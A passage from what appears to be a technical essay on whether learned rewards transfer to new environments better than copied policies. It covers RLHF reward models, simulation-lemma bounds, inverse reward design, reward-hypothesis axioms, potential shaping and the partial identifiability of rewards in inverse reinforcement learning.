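The most careful test of whether rewards are easier to learn than policies comes from fine-tuning language models, where the language model is the policy. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response people preferred. An offline method trains the language model directly on these pairs to make the preferred responses more probable. An online method first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which scores whole responses. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained on the scores.

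Online methods usually do better, even though the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the labelled pairs, and new responses from the language model add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

They first prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly those of the form

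$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_h \log\pi(a_h\mid s_h),$$

where $\xi$ is a response, $a_h$ is its next token (a word or part of a word) and $s_h$ is the text so far. This reward is the log-probability that some policy $\pi$ gives to the response. To fit the best reward of this form is to choose the best $\pi$. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then makes the probability of each response proportional to $\exp(r_\pi(\xi))$, which is just the probability that $\pi$ already gave it. The learner ends up with the policy that the offline method would have found directly.

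The reward in this proof is a soft version of $R_\pi$. An entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda=1$ that receives $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each step follows $\pi$ under any dynamics, because the penalties for unlikely tokens and the bonuses for randomising cancel exactly when the agent follows $\pi$.

In practice, the two methods performed differently when Swamy and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The policies and reward models started from the same checkpoint and used the same preference data, and both methods used the same optimiser. For the online method, they drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. The online method's win rate, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, stayed 10 to 12 points higher as they varied the amount of preference data.

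Swamy and colleagues' explanation is a new form of Ng and Russell's first premise. Reward models and policies have almost the same architecture here, so there are about as many candidate reward models as candidate policies. But neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. If the reward behind people's preferences is simpler than the policy that maximises it, the online method finds a simple reward first and then considers only policies that are optimal for such a reward. The offline method has to search among all policies. Swamy and colleagues compare this with a maze, where a few routes to the exit are enough to learn what counts as success, but learning a policy requires seeing the right direction at every junction.

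A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that scoring a summary is easier than writing one. Training on nearly three times as many prompts, with the reward model supplying the extra labels, barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the idea that the online method does better just because it trains on more samples.

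Swamy and colleagues then predicted that the online method's advantage would vanish if the reward was no simpler than the policy. In one of two tests, they simplified the policy by asking for summaries of only two words. With so few steps, there is hardly anything to plan, and one can almost read the policy directly from the scores. The online method gained at most about 1 point in this test.

The other was to make the reward more complicated by scoring each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. A reward model that computed this exactly would have to store the reference summaries, and a policy that had them could copy them out. The online method gained nothing here, although the policy could still improve, since a second pass of offline training raised the score slightly.

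The two-word result is better evidence than an explanation after the fact because it was predicted, but it could have another cause. Two words leave little room for one summary to be better than another, so any method might have gained little. GPT-4o supplied the preferences in that experiment, but this can't be the whole reason, because the online method kept an advantage when GPT-4o labelled summaries of ordinary length. Swamy and colleagues also infer simplicity from the size of the reward model that suffices, rather than measuring it directly, and claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

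Swamy and colleagues found that reward models of the form $r_\pi$ judged new pairs less accurately than reward models that score the whole response. They took this as a sign that anything equivalent to a policy is harder to learn. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) rejects a closely related explanation. It proves that a model of the form $r_\pi$ can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to produce right answers. In its experiments, such models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network once, but could not generate them. The lower accuracy therefore needs another explanation, but the two-word and ROUGE-L results do not depend on this difference in accuracy.

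Two papers suggest that the advantage of scoring over writing varies with the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with either 32 billion or 1.7 billion, and concludes that the reward model's greater capability was important for improving the policy. In the summarising experiments, by contrast, the reward model's size hardly mattered, perhaps because a summary is easier to check than a mathematical answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that language models verify facts better than they generate them only within a certain range of exposure to the data, and cites earlier work on tasks where models generate better than they verify.

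None of these experiments changes the dynamics, because a language model adds each token it chooses to the end of the text, whatever the prompt or policy. A reward model may still have to score responses unlike those it learned from, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests this. Some of its reward models learned from the responses of other language models instead of those of the policy they would later train. They became more accurate at judging the kind of responses they had learned from, but the policy did not improve when it trained on their scores.

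## Whether a correct reward carries over to a new environment

Suppose the learner already has the correct reward. According to premise 2, that reward still describes the task correctly when the dynamics change. The strength of this claim depends on what "the task" means.

If the task is to collect as much of this reward as possible, the claim is true by definition in every environment. The rival claim about policies is true in the same way if the task is to follow a certain policy, because that policy then describes the task perfectly everywhere. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward like $R_\pi$ can also express this kind of task.

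The claim is substantive only if one can identify the task without mentioning the reward. In the two-door example, the task was to reach room G, and anyone could check after the swap whether an agent had done so. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates what the designer wants from the signal that gets an agent to do it, and treats reward as the signal.

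### A guarantee under any dynamics

A reward can still transfer if it is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent plans with a reward $\hat R$ that differs from the true reward $R$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out how much return such an agent can lose. When the agent knows the dynamics exactly, the derivation takes two steps.

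An agent that follows a fixed policy $\pi$ passes through the same states with the same probabilities whichever reward one uses to score it. The two scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, so

$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat R$. The agent's loss is

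$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The first and last brackets each compare one policy under two rewards, so neither exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ under $\hat R$. The loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

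For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this comes to 1.0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 10, so the agent loses at most a tenth of the full range. The loss can be that large. For example, a single state might have two actions with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, while $\hat R$ gives 0.55 for both. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of the worse action loses 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.0.

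The dynamics do not appear in the bound, so the same limit on the agent's loss applies if someone moves walls, swaps doors or makes the floor slippery, as long as the agent replans with the new dynamics.

A fixed policy has no such limit. Suppose the agent can stay in either room and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in G. A perfect copy of the demonstrator's policy gets a total reward of 9 before the swap and 0 after it, while an agent that replans still gets 9.

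A copied policy does have a weaker guarantee, which depends on how far the dynamics have moved. Lobel and Parr also bound the change in a policy's value when the dynamics change. If at most a share $x$ of the probability at each state shifts to different next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value changes by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-x)}.$$

For $x=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 0.83. Doubling it, as before, shows that a policy that was optimal in the old environment loses at most about 1.65 in the new one. Swapping the doors makes $x$ equal to 1 and the doubled bound 18, which is uninformative because the largest possible value is 10. Copying the old policy is therefore provably safe after small changes, while replanning with a nearly correct reward is safe after changes of any size.

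### Errors in places nobody visited

The bound requires $\hat R$ to be accurate at every state, including states that no demonstrator entered. In one environment, a mistake in the reward matters only where the agent might go, but new dynamics can take the agent to other states. A reward that is exact wherever the demonstrator went but wrong by 1 in a single unvisited state has $\varepsilon=1$, and the bound rises to 20. The reward for taking door a is also far from the true reward, both at the start and in room G.

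Closeness to the true reward is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Doubling every reward can make $\varepsilon$ large but does not change the best policy. Measuring a reward's distance from the true one is therefore not enough to tell whether it will transfer.

### What replanning costs

An agent that has the new dynamics can plan before acting in the new environment, though planning may take a lot of computation. If its plan falls short of the best value under $\hat R$ by $\delta$, the bound grows by $\delta$. An agent without the new dynamics has to learn them by trial, which can take many attempts. If a move sometimes fails and the true failure rate is 30%, it takes about 8,000 attempts to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the rate might differ between squares, the agent must repeat this for each square and direction.

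Errors in the new map can cause larger losses than errors in the reward. A planner with the exact reward and a map that misplaces 1% of the probability at each state can lose up to about 1.65 by the bound just given, compared with 1.0 for a planner with the exact map and a reward that is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The copied policy has the same bound of 1.65 because it is also optimal for dynamics slightly different from those in which it is used.

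New trials can also cause harm, for example with a car or a surgical robot. A copied policy needs no exploration, so it may be the better choice when the environment has changed only a little and mistakes could cause serious harm.

### Rewards written for one environment

So far we have assumed that the reward is nearly correct in every environment. Designers can't easily check this, because they adjust a reward by watching the agent in the environments they have.

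*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects no other terrain and writes a reward that is correct on every square of the training map. The robot then encounters lava. Because she never thought about lava, the reward there is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight through it.

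They propose to treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The evidence comes from the environment she had in mind, where a reward is a likely choice to the extent that it produces behaviour she would value. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w$ a candidate for the weights she really has, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid \tilde w,\tilde M\,]\big),$$

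where $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot might follow in $\tilde M$ when guided by $\tilde w$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along it, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate $w$. The training map contains no lava, so the count for lava is zero on every trajectory, and the weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The robot ends up confident about grass and as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

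To act under this uncertainty, the robot in the experiments draws several sets of weights from the distribution, scores each square by the least favourable set, and picks the path that scores best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and tested on maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than one that maximised the written reward as given. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings per square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a linear function of the readings. When a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because a lava square could be classified as a target.

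"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is linear in the available features. This assumption would fail if the robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue.

The Lavaland example does not contradict premise 2. The designer's true reward penalises lava, and an agent that planned with it would have been safe. But she never wrote that reward down, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes it as something the designer knows implicitly. A reward written and tested in one environment has much the same weakness as a policy copied in that environment, since nobody has checked either beyond it. One response is to collect evidence from more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018),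 the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into an estimate of one general reward.

### Rewards for agents that cannot plan far

Even a designer who knows exactly what she wants may do better to give the agent a different reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, study this choice, which later papers call the optimal reward problem. The designer has a measure $F$ of how well an agent's whole life has gone, a set $\mathcal R$ of rewards she could build in, and a range of environments $M$ the agent may face. She looks for

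$$R^\star=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_M\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\mid \text{an agent guided by } R \text{ lives through } h \text{ in } M\big].$$

If the measure $F$ is a discounted sum of rewards, those rewards are a solution for an agent that can plan without limit, but they may not be for a limited agent. For example, a robot might plan only three steps ahead in a corridor of twenty squares, with a reward of 1 at the eastern end. Until it is within three squares of the end, every plan it considers yields zero reward, so it wanders. If the designer adds a small reward that rises with each square to the east, the robot walks straight to the goal. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, uses the term weak mitigation for this effect, in which a well-chosen reward makes up for some of the agent's limits.

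The added reward fits that corridor. If someone blocks it and opens a detour that begins with ten squares west, the robot stays at the barrier, because every three-step plan that leads away looks worse. The designer would have to choose a new added reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, automate this choice by adjusting the reward from the agent's experience as it acts.

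Here the designer's measure $F$ carries over to the new building, but the robot's internal reward doesn't. The transfer claim is about rewards that state what somebody wants. Many rewards that engineers use also contain hints about how to get it, and those hints can be wrong in a new environment, just as a policy can.

### Tasks that a reward cannot state

Some tasks have no suitable reward even for an agent that plans perfectly. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that should maximize its probability of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action 1 leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action 2 leads to the goal while avoiding bad states, except that with probability $p$ the agent slips into one and stays there forever. Action 1 always fails and action 2 succeeds with probability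 $1-p$, so the agent should always choose action 2.

Littman and colleagues give the goal a reward of 1, each step in a bad state a penalty of $r$, and set $\gamma=0.8$. Action 1 is then worth $0.64-0.8r$ and action 2 is worth $0.64(1-p)-4pr$. The agent prefers action 2 when

$$r\,(0.8-4p)>0.64\,p.$$

At a slip probability of 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At 0.2 or higher, no penalty works, because increasing it counts more heavily against the risk of being stuck than against the brief detour. The designer wants to distinguish no contact with bad states from any contact, but the reward depends on the number of contacts. A penalty tuned on a dry floor can therefore produce the wrong behaviour on a wet one, even though the task is the same.

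Abel and colleagues prove that, even in a single environment, some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that ignores earlier history. They define a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Their smallest example has two states, two actions, and a rule that the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the discounted reward it collects in one state from always choosing action 1 or action 2 there, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same for the other state. The acceptable policies are worth $x_1+y_2$ and $x_2+y_1$, and the unacceptable ones $x_1+y_1$ and $x_2+y_2$. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. A more familiar task with no such reward lets an agent on a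 grid walk in any direction as long as it never turns.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People rarely want a random set of policies, so the tasks they do care about may be easier or harder to express with a reward.

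Abel and colleagues also consider using one reward in several environments, the case that bears most directly on the transfer claim. In their example, an agent starts at random in state X or state Y. In one environment, action 1 keeps it where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In the first environment, this means getting to X and staying there, so a reward for being in X works. In the second, it means getting to Y and staying there, which requires a reward for being in Y instead. No reward that depends only on the state works in both, and Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit.

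This conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The proof covers only rewards on states, as they say, and a reward for taking the prescribed actions would work in both environments. They suspect that similar cases exist for other forms of reward but do not give one. More important, they define the task as a fixed set of policies, so the right actions stay the same while the apparent goal changes, the reverse of what happened when the doors were swapped. Someone who thinks of tasks as goals would not expect one reward to work in both environments.

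Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a list of environments and either finds one reward that works in all of them or reports that none exists. Each environment puts linear constraints on the reward, such as requiring one policy to be worth more than another, and the algorithm combines the constraints from the whole list. The designer has to know the list in advance.

### Conditions under which a reward is enough

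*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in a way that suits the transfer claim better. A goal is a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. These preferences are specified without reference to the environment, which only determines what histories can happen.

They prove that a reward expresses such a goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility:

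- completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent;
- transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth is new. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must shrink the difference in preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step but not on the histories. When all five hold, there is a reward $r$ such that the utility of a history is

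$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is whatever follows the step $t$. Since the preferences cover every possible history, the same $r$ and $\gamma$ are correct in any environment with the same observations and actions. This gives premise 2 a justification that does not depend on defining the task as a reward.

The discount factor in this theorem can vary from step to step, which is enough to solve the slippery floor problem. Suppose a step in a bad state has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0, so that nothing afterwards counts. Reaching the goal has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. A history then has a utility of 1 if the agent reaches the goal without entering a bad state and 0 otherwise, so action 2 is best at every slip probability below 1. The version that failed to transfer combined a penalty with a constant discount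 factor.

The rule that the agent must take different actions in the two states breaks the fifth axiom. Which action is better in one state depends on what the agent did in the other, so changing the first step reverses the ranking of the same two continuations. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that fixes this by adding information to the state. If the state records the agent's earlier choice, a reward can depend on that choice.

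Violations of independence are harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can cause them. Suppose a courier wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. One route earns 50 and uses 10 litres, and another earns 80 and uses 15. The courier has to take the first. Now suppose half of all working days, chosen at random, are cancelled. The second route then uses only 7.5 litres a day on average, so the courier should switch to it. A reward of earnings minus a price per litre picks the first route only if the price is above 6. Cancelling half the days halves both totals, so any given price still picks the same route. No price picks the right route in both situations, so here the violation of independence also prevents the reward from transferring.

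People may well have goals that a reward cannot express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward can encode only goals for which any two outcomes can be compared on one scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a reward can express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent would be able to do as well as what it does. In reply to the evidence of human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's behaviour from the goals they would state. That distinction helps a designer who writes down her goals, but a learner that observes only behaviour cannot easily use it.

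### Logical specifications

If some tasks are hard to state as rewards, another kind of description might transfer better. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) argue for logical specifications, which they call an "easily transferable" formalism. A specification divides trajectories of a fixed length into those that satisfy the task and those that don't. It can refer to the past, as in "never recharge after getting wet unless you have dried off since".

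They argue against rewards using the example of a robot on a grid that must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. They infer a reward from demonstrations with a standard maximum-entropy IRL method. With a discount factor of 0.69, the robot avoids the lava and recharges. They then remove one charging tile and keep the same reward, and the robot crosses the lava to reach another charging tile.

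The discount factor may explain this, since a reward of 1 is worth about 0.33 three steps away and 0.05 eight steps away. When the only safe route is long, the recharge is worth so little that a short route through lava can look better despite the penalty. The designer could raise the penalty, but the penalty needed depends on the map. The example involves an inferred reward, so it doesn't show that the demonstrator's true reward would have failed.

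Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer a specification by looking for one that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random actions would. They gave a robot five demonstrations and 930 candidate specifications. In about 95 seconds, the method found exactly the rule about not recharging while wet. They conclude that an agent that satisfies this rule and the rule about lava will still satisfy both after changes such as the missing tile.

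This conclusion follows from the definition of a specification, just as a reward transfers by definition if the task is defined as maximising it. The missing tile also tests a rule that the robot didn't learn. The robot was programmed to recharge and avoid lava, and it learned only the rule about getting wet. The comparison is therefore between a rule about lava that people wrote and a reward that an algorithm inferred.

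Specifications can also fail in a new environment. If the remaining charging tile is too far away to reach within the fixed trajectory length, every trajectory fails, and an agent that cares only about satisfying the whole specification has no reason to avoid lava, whereas a reward would still rank the failed trajectories. A rule about red tiles also doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody thought to name, as in Lavaland.

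Plain temporal logic also lacks rewards' tolerance of small errors. Littman and colleagues consider the instruction to stay in a good state forever. If one action keeps the agent there with certainty and another with probability 0.9999 per step, the first satisfies the instruction and the second almost surely fails eventually. No finite number of trials can reliably distinguish them. Littman and colleagues' remedy is to let each requirement lapse with a fixed probability at every step, which works much like discounting but means the agent is no longer required to stay forever. If that probability is 10%, the second action succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a small error in the map matters little.

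Learning specifications from behaviour is difficult because there are infinitely many candidates, the learner does not know in advance how much of the past matters, and no gradient guides the search (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*). Their method can identify some tasks from one or two demonstrations.

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) describes a language in which a user writes goals and safety constraints as logical statements, which a program then compiles into a reward function for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Different reward functions can often encode the same task, and which one the compiler produces can greatly affect how fast the agent learns.

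## Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

The third premise of the transfer argument is that the demonstrator's behaviour reveals the reward function, at least closely enough to plan with. Behaviour does not reveal the reward exactly, because a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and identify it as a key issue in all the cases they study. Later researchers worked out how large this set is and found that rewards which agree in the demonstrator's environment can disagree completely in another one.

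### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and number the actions in each state so that the demonstrator always takes action $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state under action $a$. The value of the demonstrator's policy is the reward in the present state plus the discounted value of the next one, $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which solves to $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, so that $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

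$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the same starting point.

The condition is linear in $R$, so doubling a reward function that satisfies it, or adding two that do, gives another that satisfies it. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal. In the two-door example, the condition reduces to $R(G)\ge R(H)$, which half of all possible pairs of room rewards satisfy.

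Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward that makes the observed policy look better than its rivals by the widest margin. In each state, one takes the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best action, and adds up the gaps:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\ne a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\big](s)\;-\;\kappa\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the two additions. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, the reward could grow without limit, since doubling it doubles the margin. The penalty with weight $\kappa$ favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. The whole problem is a linear programme, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

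With $R_{\max}=1$, the sum for the two doors is $R(G)-R(H)$ minus the penalty. The best choice is 1 for room G and −1 for room H if $\kappa$ is below 1, and zero everywhere if $\kappa$ is above 1. No value of $\kappa$ makes the true reward of 1 and 0 the only best choice. The reward of 1 and −1 is proportional to the one that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm found, so a learner that uses it will also keep trying the jammed door.

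The method is a heuristic because the demonstrator's behaviour gives no reason to prefer a wide margin. People often choose between options that they like almost equally, and a learner that maximises the margin will overestimate how strongly they prefer the one they chose. Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics" and, according to The Gradient, said that other useful ones may exist.

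### Potential shaping

One way of changing a reward is harmless in any environment. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same if one picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$:

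$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\dots$$

The terms $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. (In a task that ends, $\Phi$ has to be zero once the episode is over.) The return of every trajectory from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best, whatever the dynamics.

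Shaping changes when the agent receives rewards. It can move a reward one step earlier, discounted so that the agent is indifferent to the change, or impose a penalty now and offset it with a later reward. An observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell when the demonstrator was rewarded.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can alter the optimal policy in some environment. In a single environment, though, more changes are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Those that are harmless only under the old dynamics can alter the optimal policy when the reward is transferred to new dynamics.

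### How the old dynamics get into a reward

In the two-door example, shaping with $\Phi(G)=1$ and $\Phi=0$ everywhere else moves the reward from room G to the step that leads into it. The step from the start into room G now has a reward of $0+0.9\times1-0=0.9$. Being in room G has a reward of $1+0-1=0$, because the episode then ends. Every other step still has a reward of 0.

Under the old dynamics, door a always leads to G. A learner that looks for a reward of the form $R(s,a)$ can therefore write the shaped reward as 0.9 for taking door a and 0 for everything else. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, because an entropy-regularised demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ would take door a 71% of the time under either this reward or the true one. The same reward sent the agent into room H when the doors were swapped.

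The same shaping written as $R(s,a,s')$ still works after the swap. It gives a reward of 0.9 for a step that ends in G, so an agent given the new dynamics takes door b. The problem came from averaging the shaping over the next states with the old probabilities, not from the shaping itself.

Averaging a reward over outcomes can make it transfer badly, even without shaping. Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor, where it slips 10% of the time and each fall has a reward of −10, or take a detour with a reward of −2. $R(s,a)$ stores the average reward for crossing, which is −1, so crossing is better. If the floor gets wetter and the robot slips 40% of the time, the average reward for crossing drops to −4, but the stored reward is still −1. A robot that plans with the stored reward keeps crossing and loses twice as much as it would on the detour.

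The demonstrations do not determine a single reward function of the form $R(s,a,s')$. Door a never led to room H in them, so the learner can assign any reward to that step. For example, a reward function that gives 0.9 for reaching G through door a and 5 for reaching H through door a fits the demonstrations just as well. After the swap, an agent maximising it goes into H.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such changes S′-redistribution. They alter the rewards for individual next states but keep the average reward for each action the same. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward function might give 3 for a step straight to the right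 and 0 for diagonal steps. Another might give −3 for a step straight to the right and 3 for each of the two diagonals. If steps to the left have the opposite signs, both functions average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. A demonstrator on the slippery grid would therefore behave the same way under both. If the grid were no longer slippery and every move went where the agent intended, the agent would go right under the first function and left under the second.

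### What one demonstrator reveals

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards of the form $R(s,a)$ fit an entropy-regularised demonstrator. They assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, along with the dynamics, the discount factor and $\lambda$. Choose any function $v$ of the state. There is then exactly one reward under which the demonstrator would follow the observed policy $\pi$ and have $v$ as its value function:

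$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The observations place no restriction on $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. On a grid of 10,000 squares with four moves, this leaves 10,000 numbers free. Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by a shaping term averaged over the old dynamics, as in the two-door example.

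If $v$ is zero everywhere, the formula gives $R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, a reward that makes an entropy-regularised agent follow $\pi$ under any dynamics. So one valid solution to the IRL problem is behavioural cloning written as a reward. Cao and colleagues note that choosing a constant $v$ amounts to assuming the demonstrator is myopic and considers only the immediate reward.

Skalse and Abate extend the analysis to rewards of the form $R(s,a,s')$ and to three kinds of demonstrator: entropy-regularised, Boltzmann-rational and optimal. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal action values, without counting future bonuses for randomising. The first two kinds reveal the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, and even that requires the observer to see every optimal action in every state. If the demonstrator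 breaks ties by always picking the same action, the observer may infer a reward with different optimal policies even for the original environment.

As long as the environment stays the same, every reward that fits the two noisy demonstrators ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it doesn't matter which one the learner chooses. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee relies on a similar fact. It did not need the true reward because the learner acted in the same environment as the demonstrator.

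An observer can learn more about the reward when the demonstrator has a deadline. Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator with a fixed number of steps left, whose policy changes as time runs out even though its reward for each step stays the same. They prove that an observer who knows the reward for the final state can recover the whole reward, up to a constant, from a single environment if two conditions hold. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps from the start, and the available actions must be varied enough that different plans lead it to spend time in sufficiently different states. In a deterministic environment where the demonstrator can stay put at the start and reach any state within $d$ moves, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough.

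A deadline helps distinguish a reward for being in a room from a reward for taking a door. Suppose a bell sometimes ends the episode before any reward for being in the room is given, and the demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ knows when it is about to ring. If the reward is for being in room G, the demonstrator then has no reason to prefer either door and picks each half of the time, but if the reward is for taking door a, it still picks that door 71% of the time. Its choice at the last step before the bell depends only on the immediate rewards. Most work on IRL assumes an endless task with a fixed policy, which has no last step.

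### Why even a small change can break transfer

In the two-door example, one can write down everything the demonstrator reveals. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the rewards for taking the two doors, and $g$ and $h$ the rewards for being in G and H. The split of 71 to 29, with $\lambda=1$, shows that door a is worth 0.9 more than door b:

$$(r_a-r_b)+0.9\,(g-h)=0.9.$$

The observer learns the total but not how it is split between the doors and the rooms. The true reward puts all of it in the rooms ($g-h=1$), while the reward that failed puts all of it on the doors ($g-h=0$).

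When someone swaps the doors, the second term changes sign, and door a's lead over door b becomes $0.9-1.8\,(g-h)$. An inferred reward therefore picks the right door after the swap exactly when $g-h$ is greater than one half. When each door instead leads to the wrong room with probability $\varepsilon$, the lead is

$$0.9-1.8\,\varepsilon\,(g-h).$$

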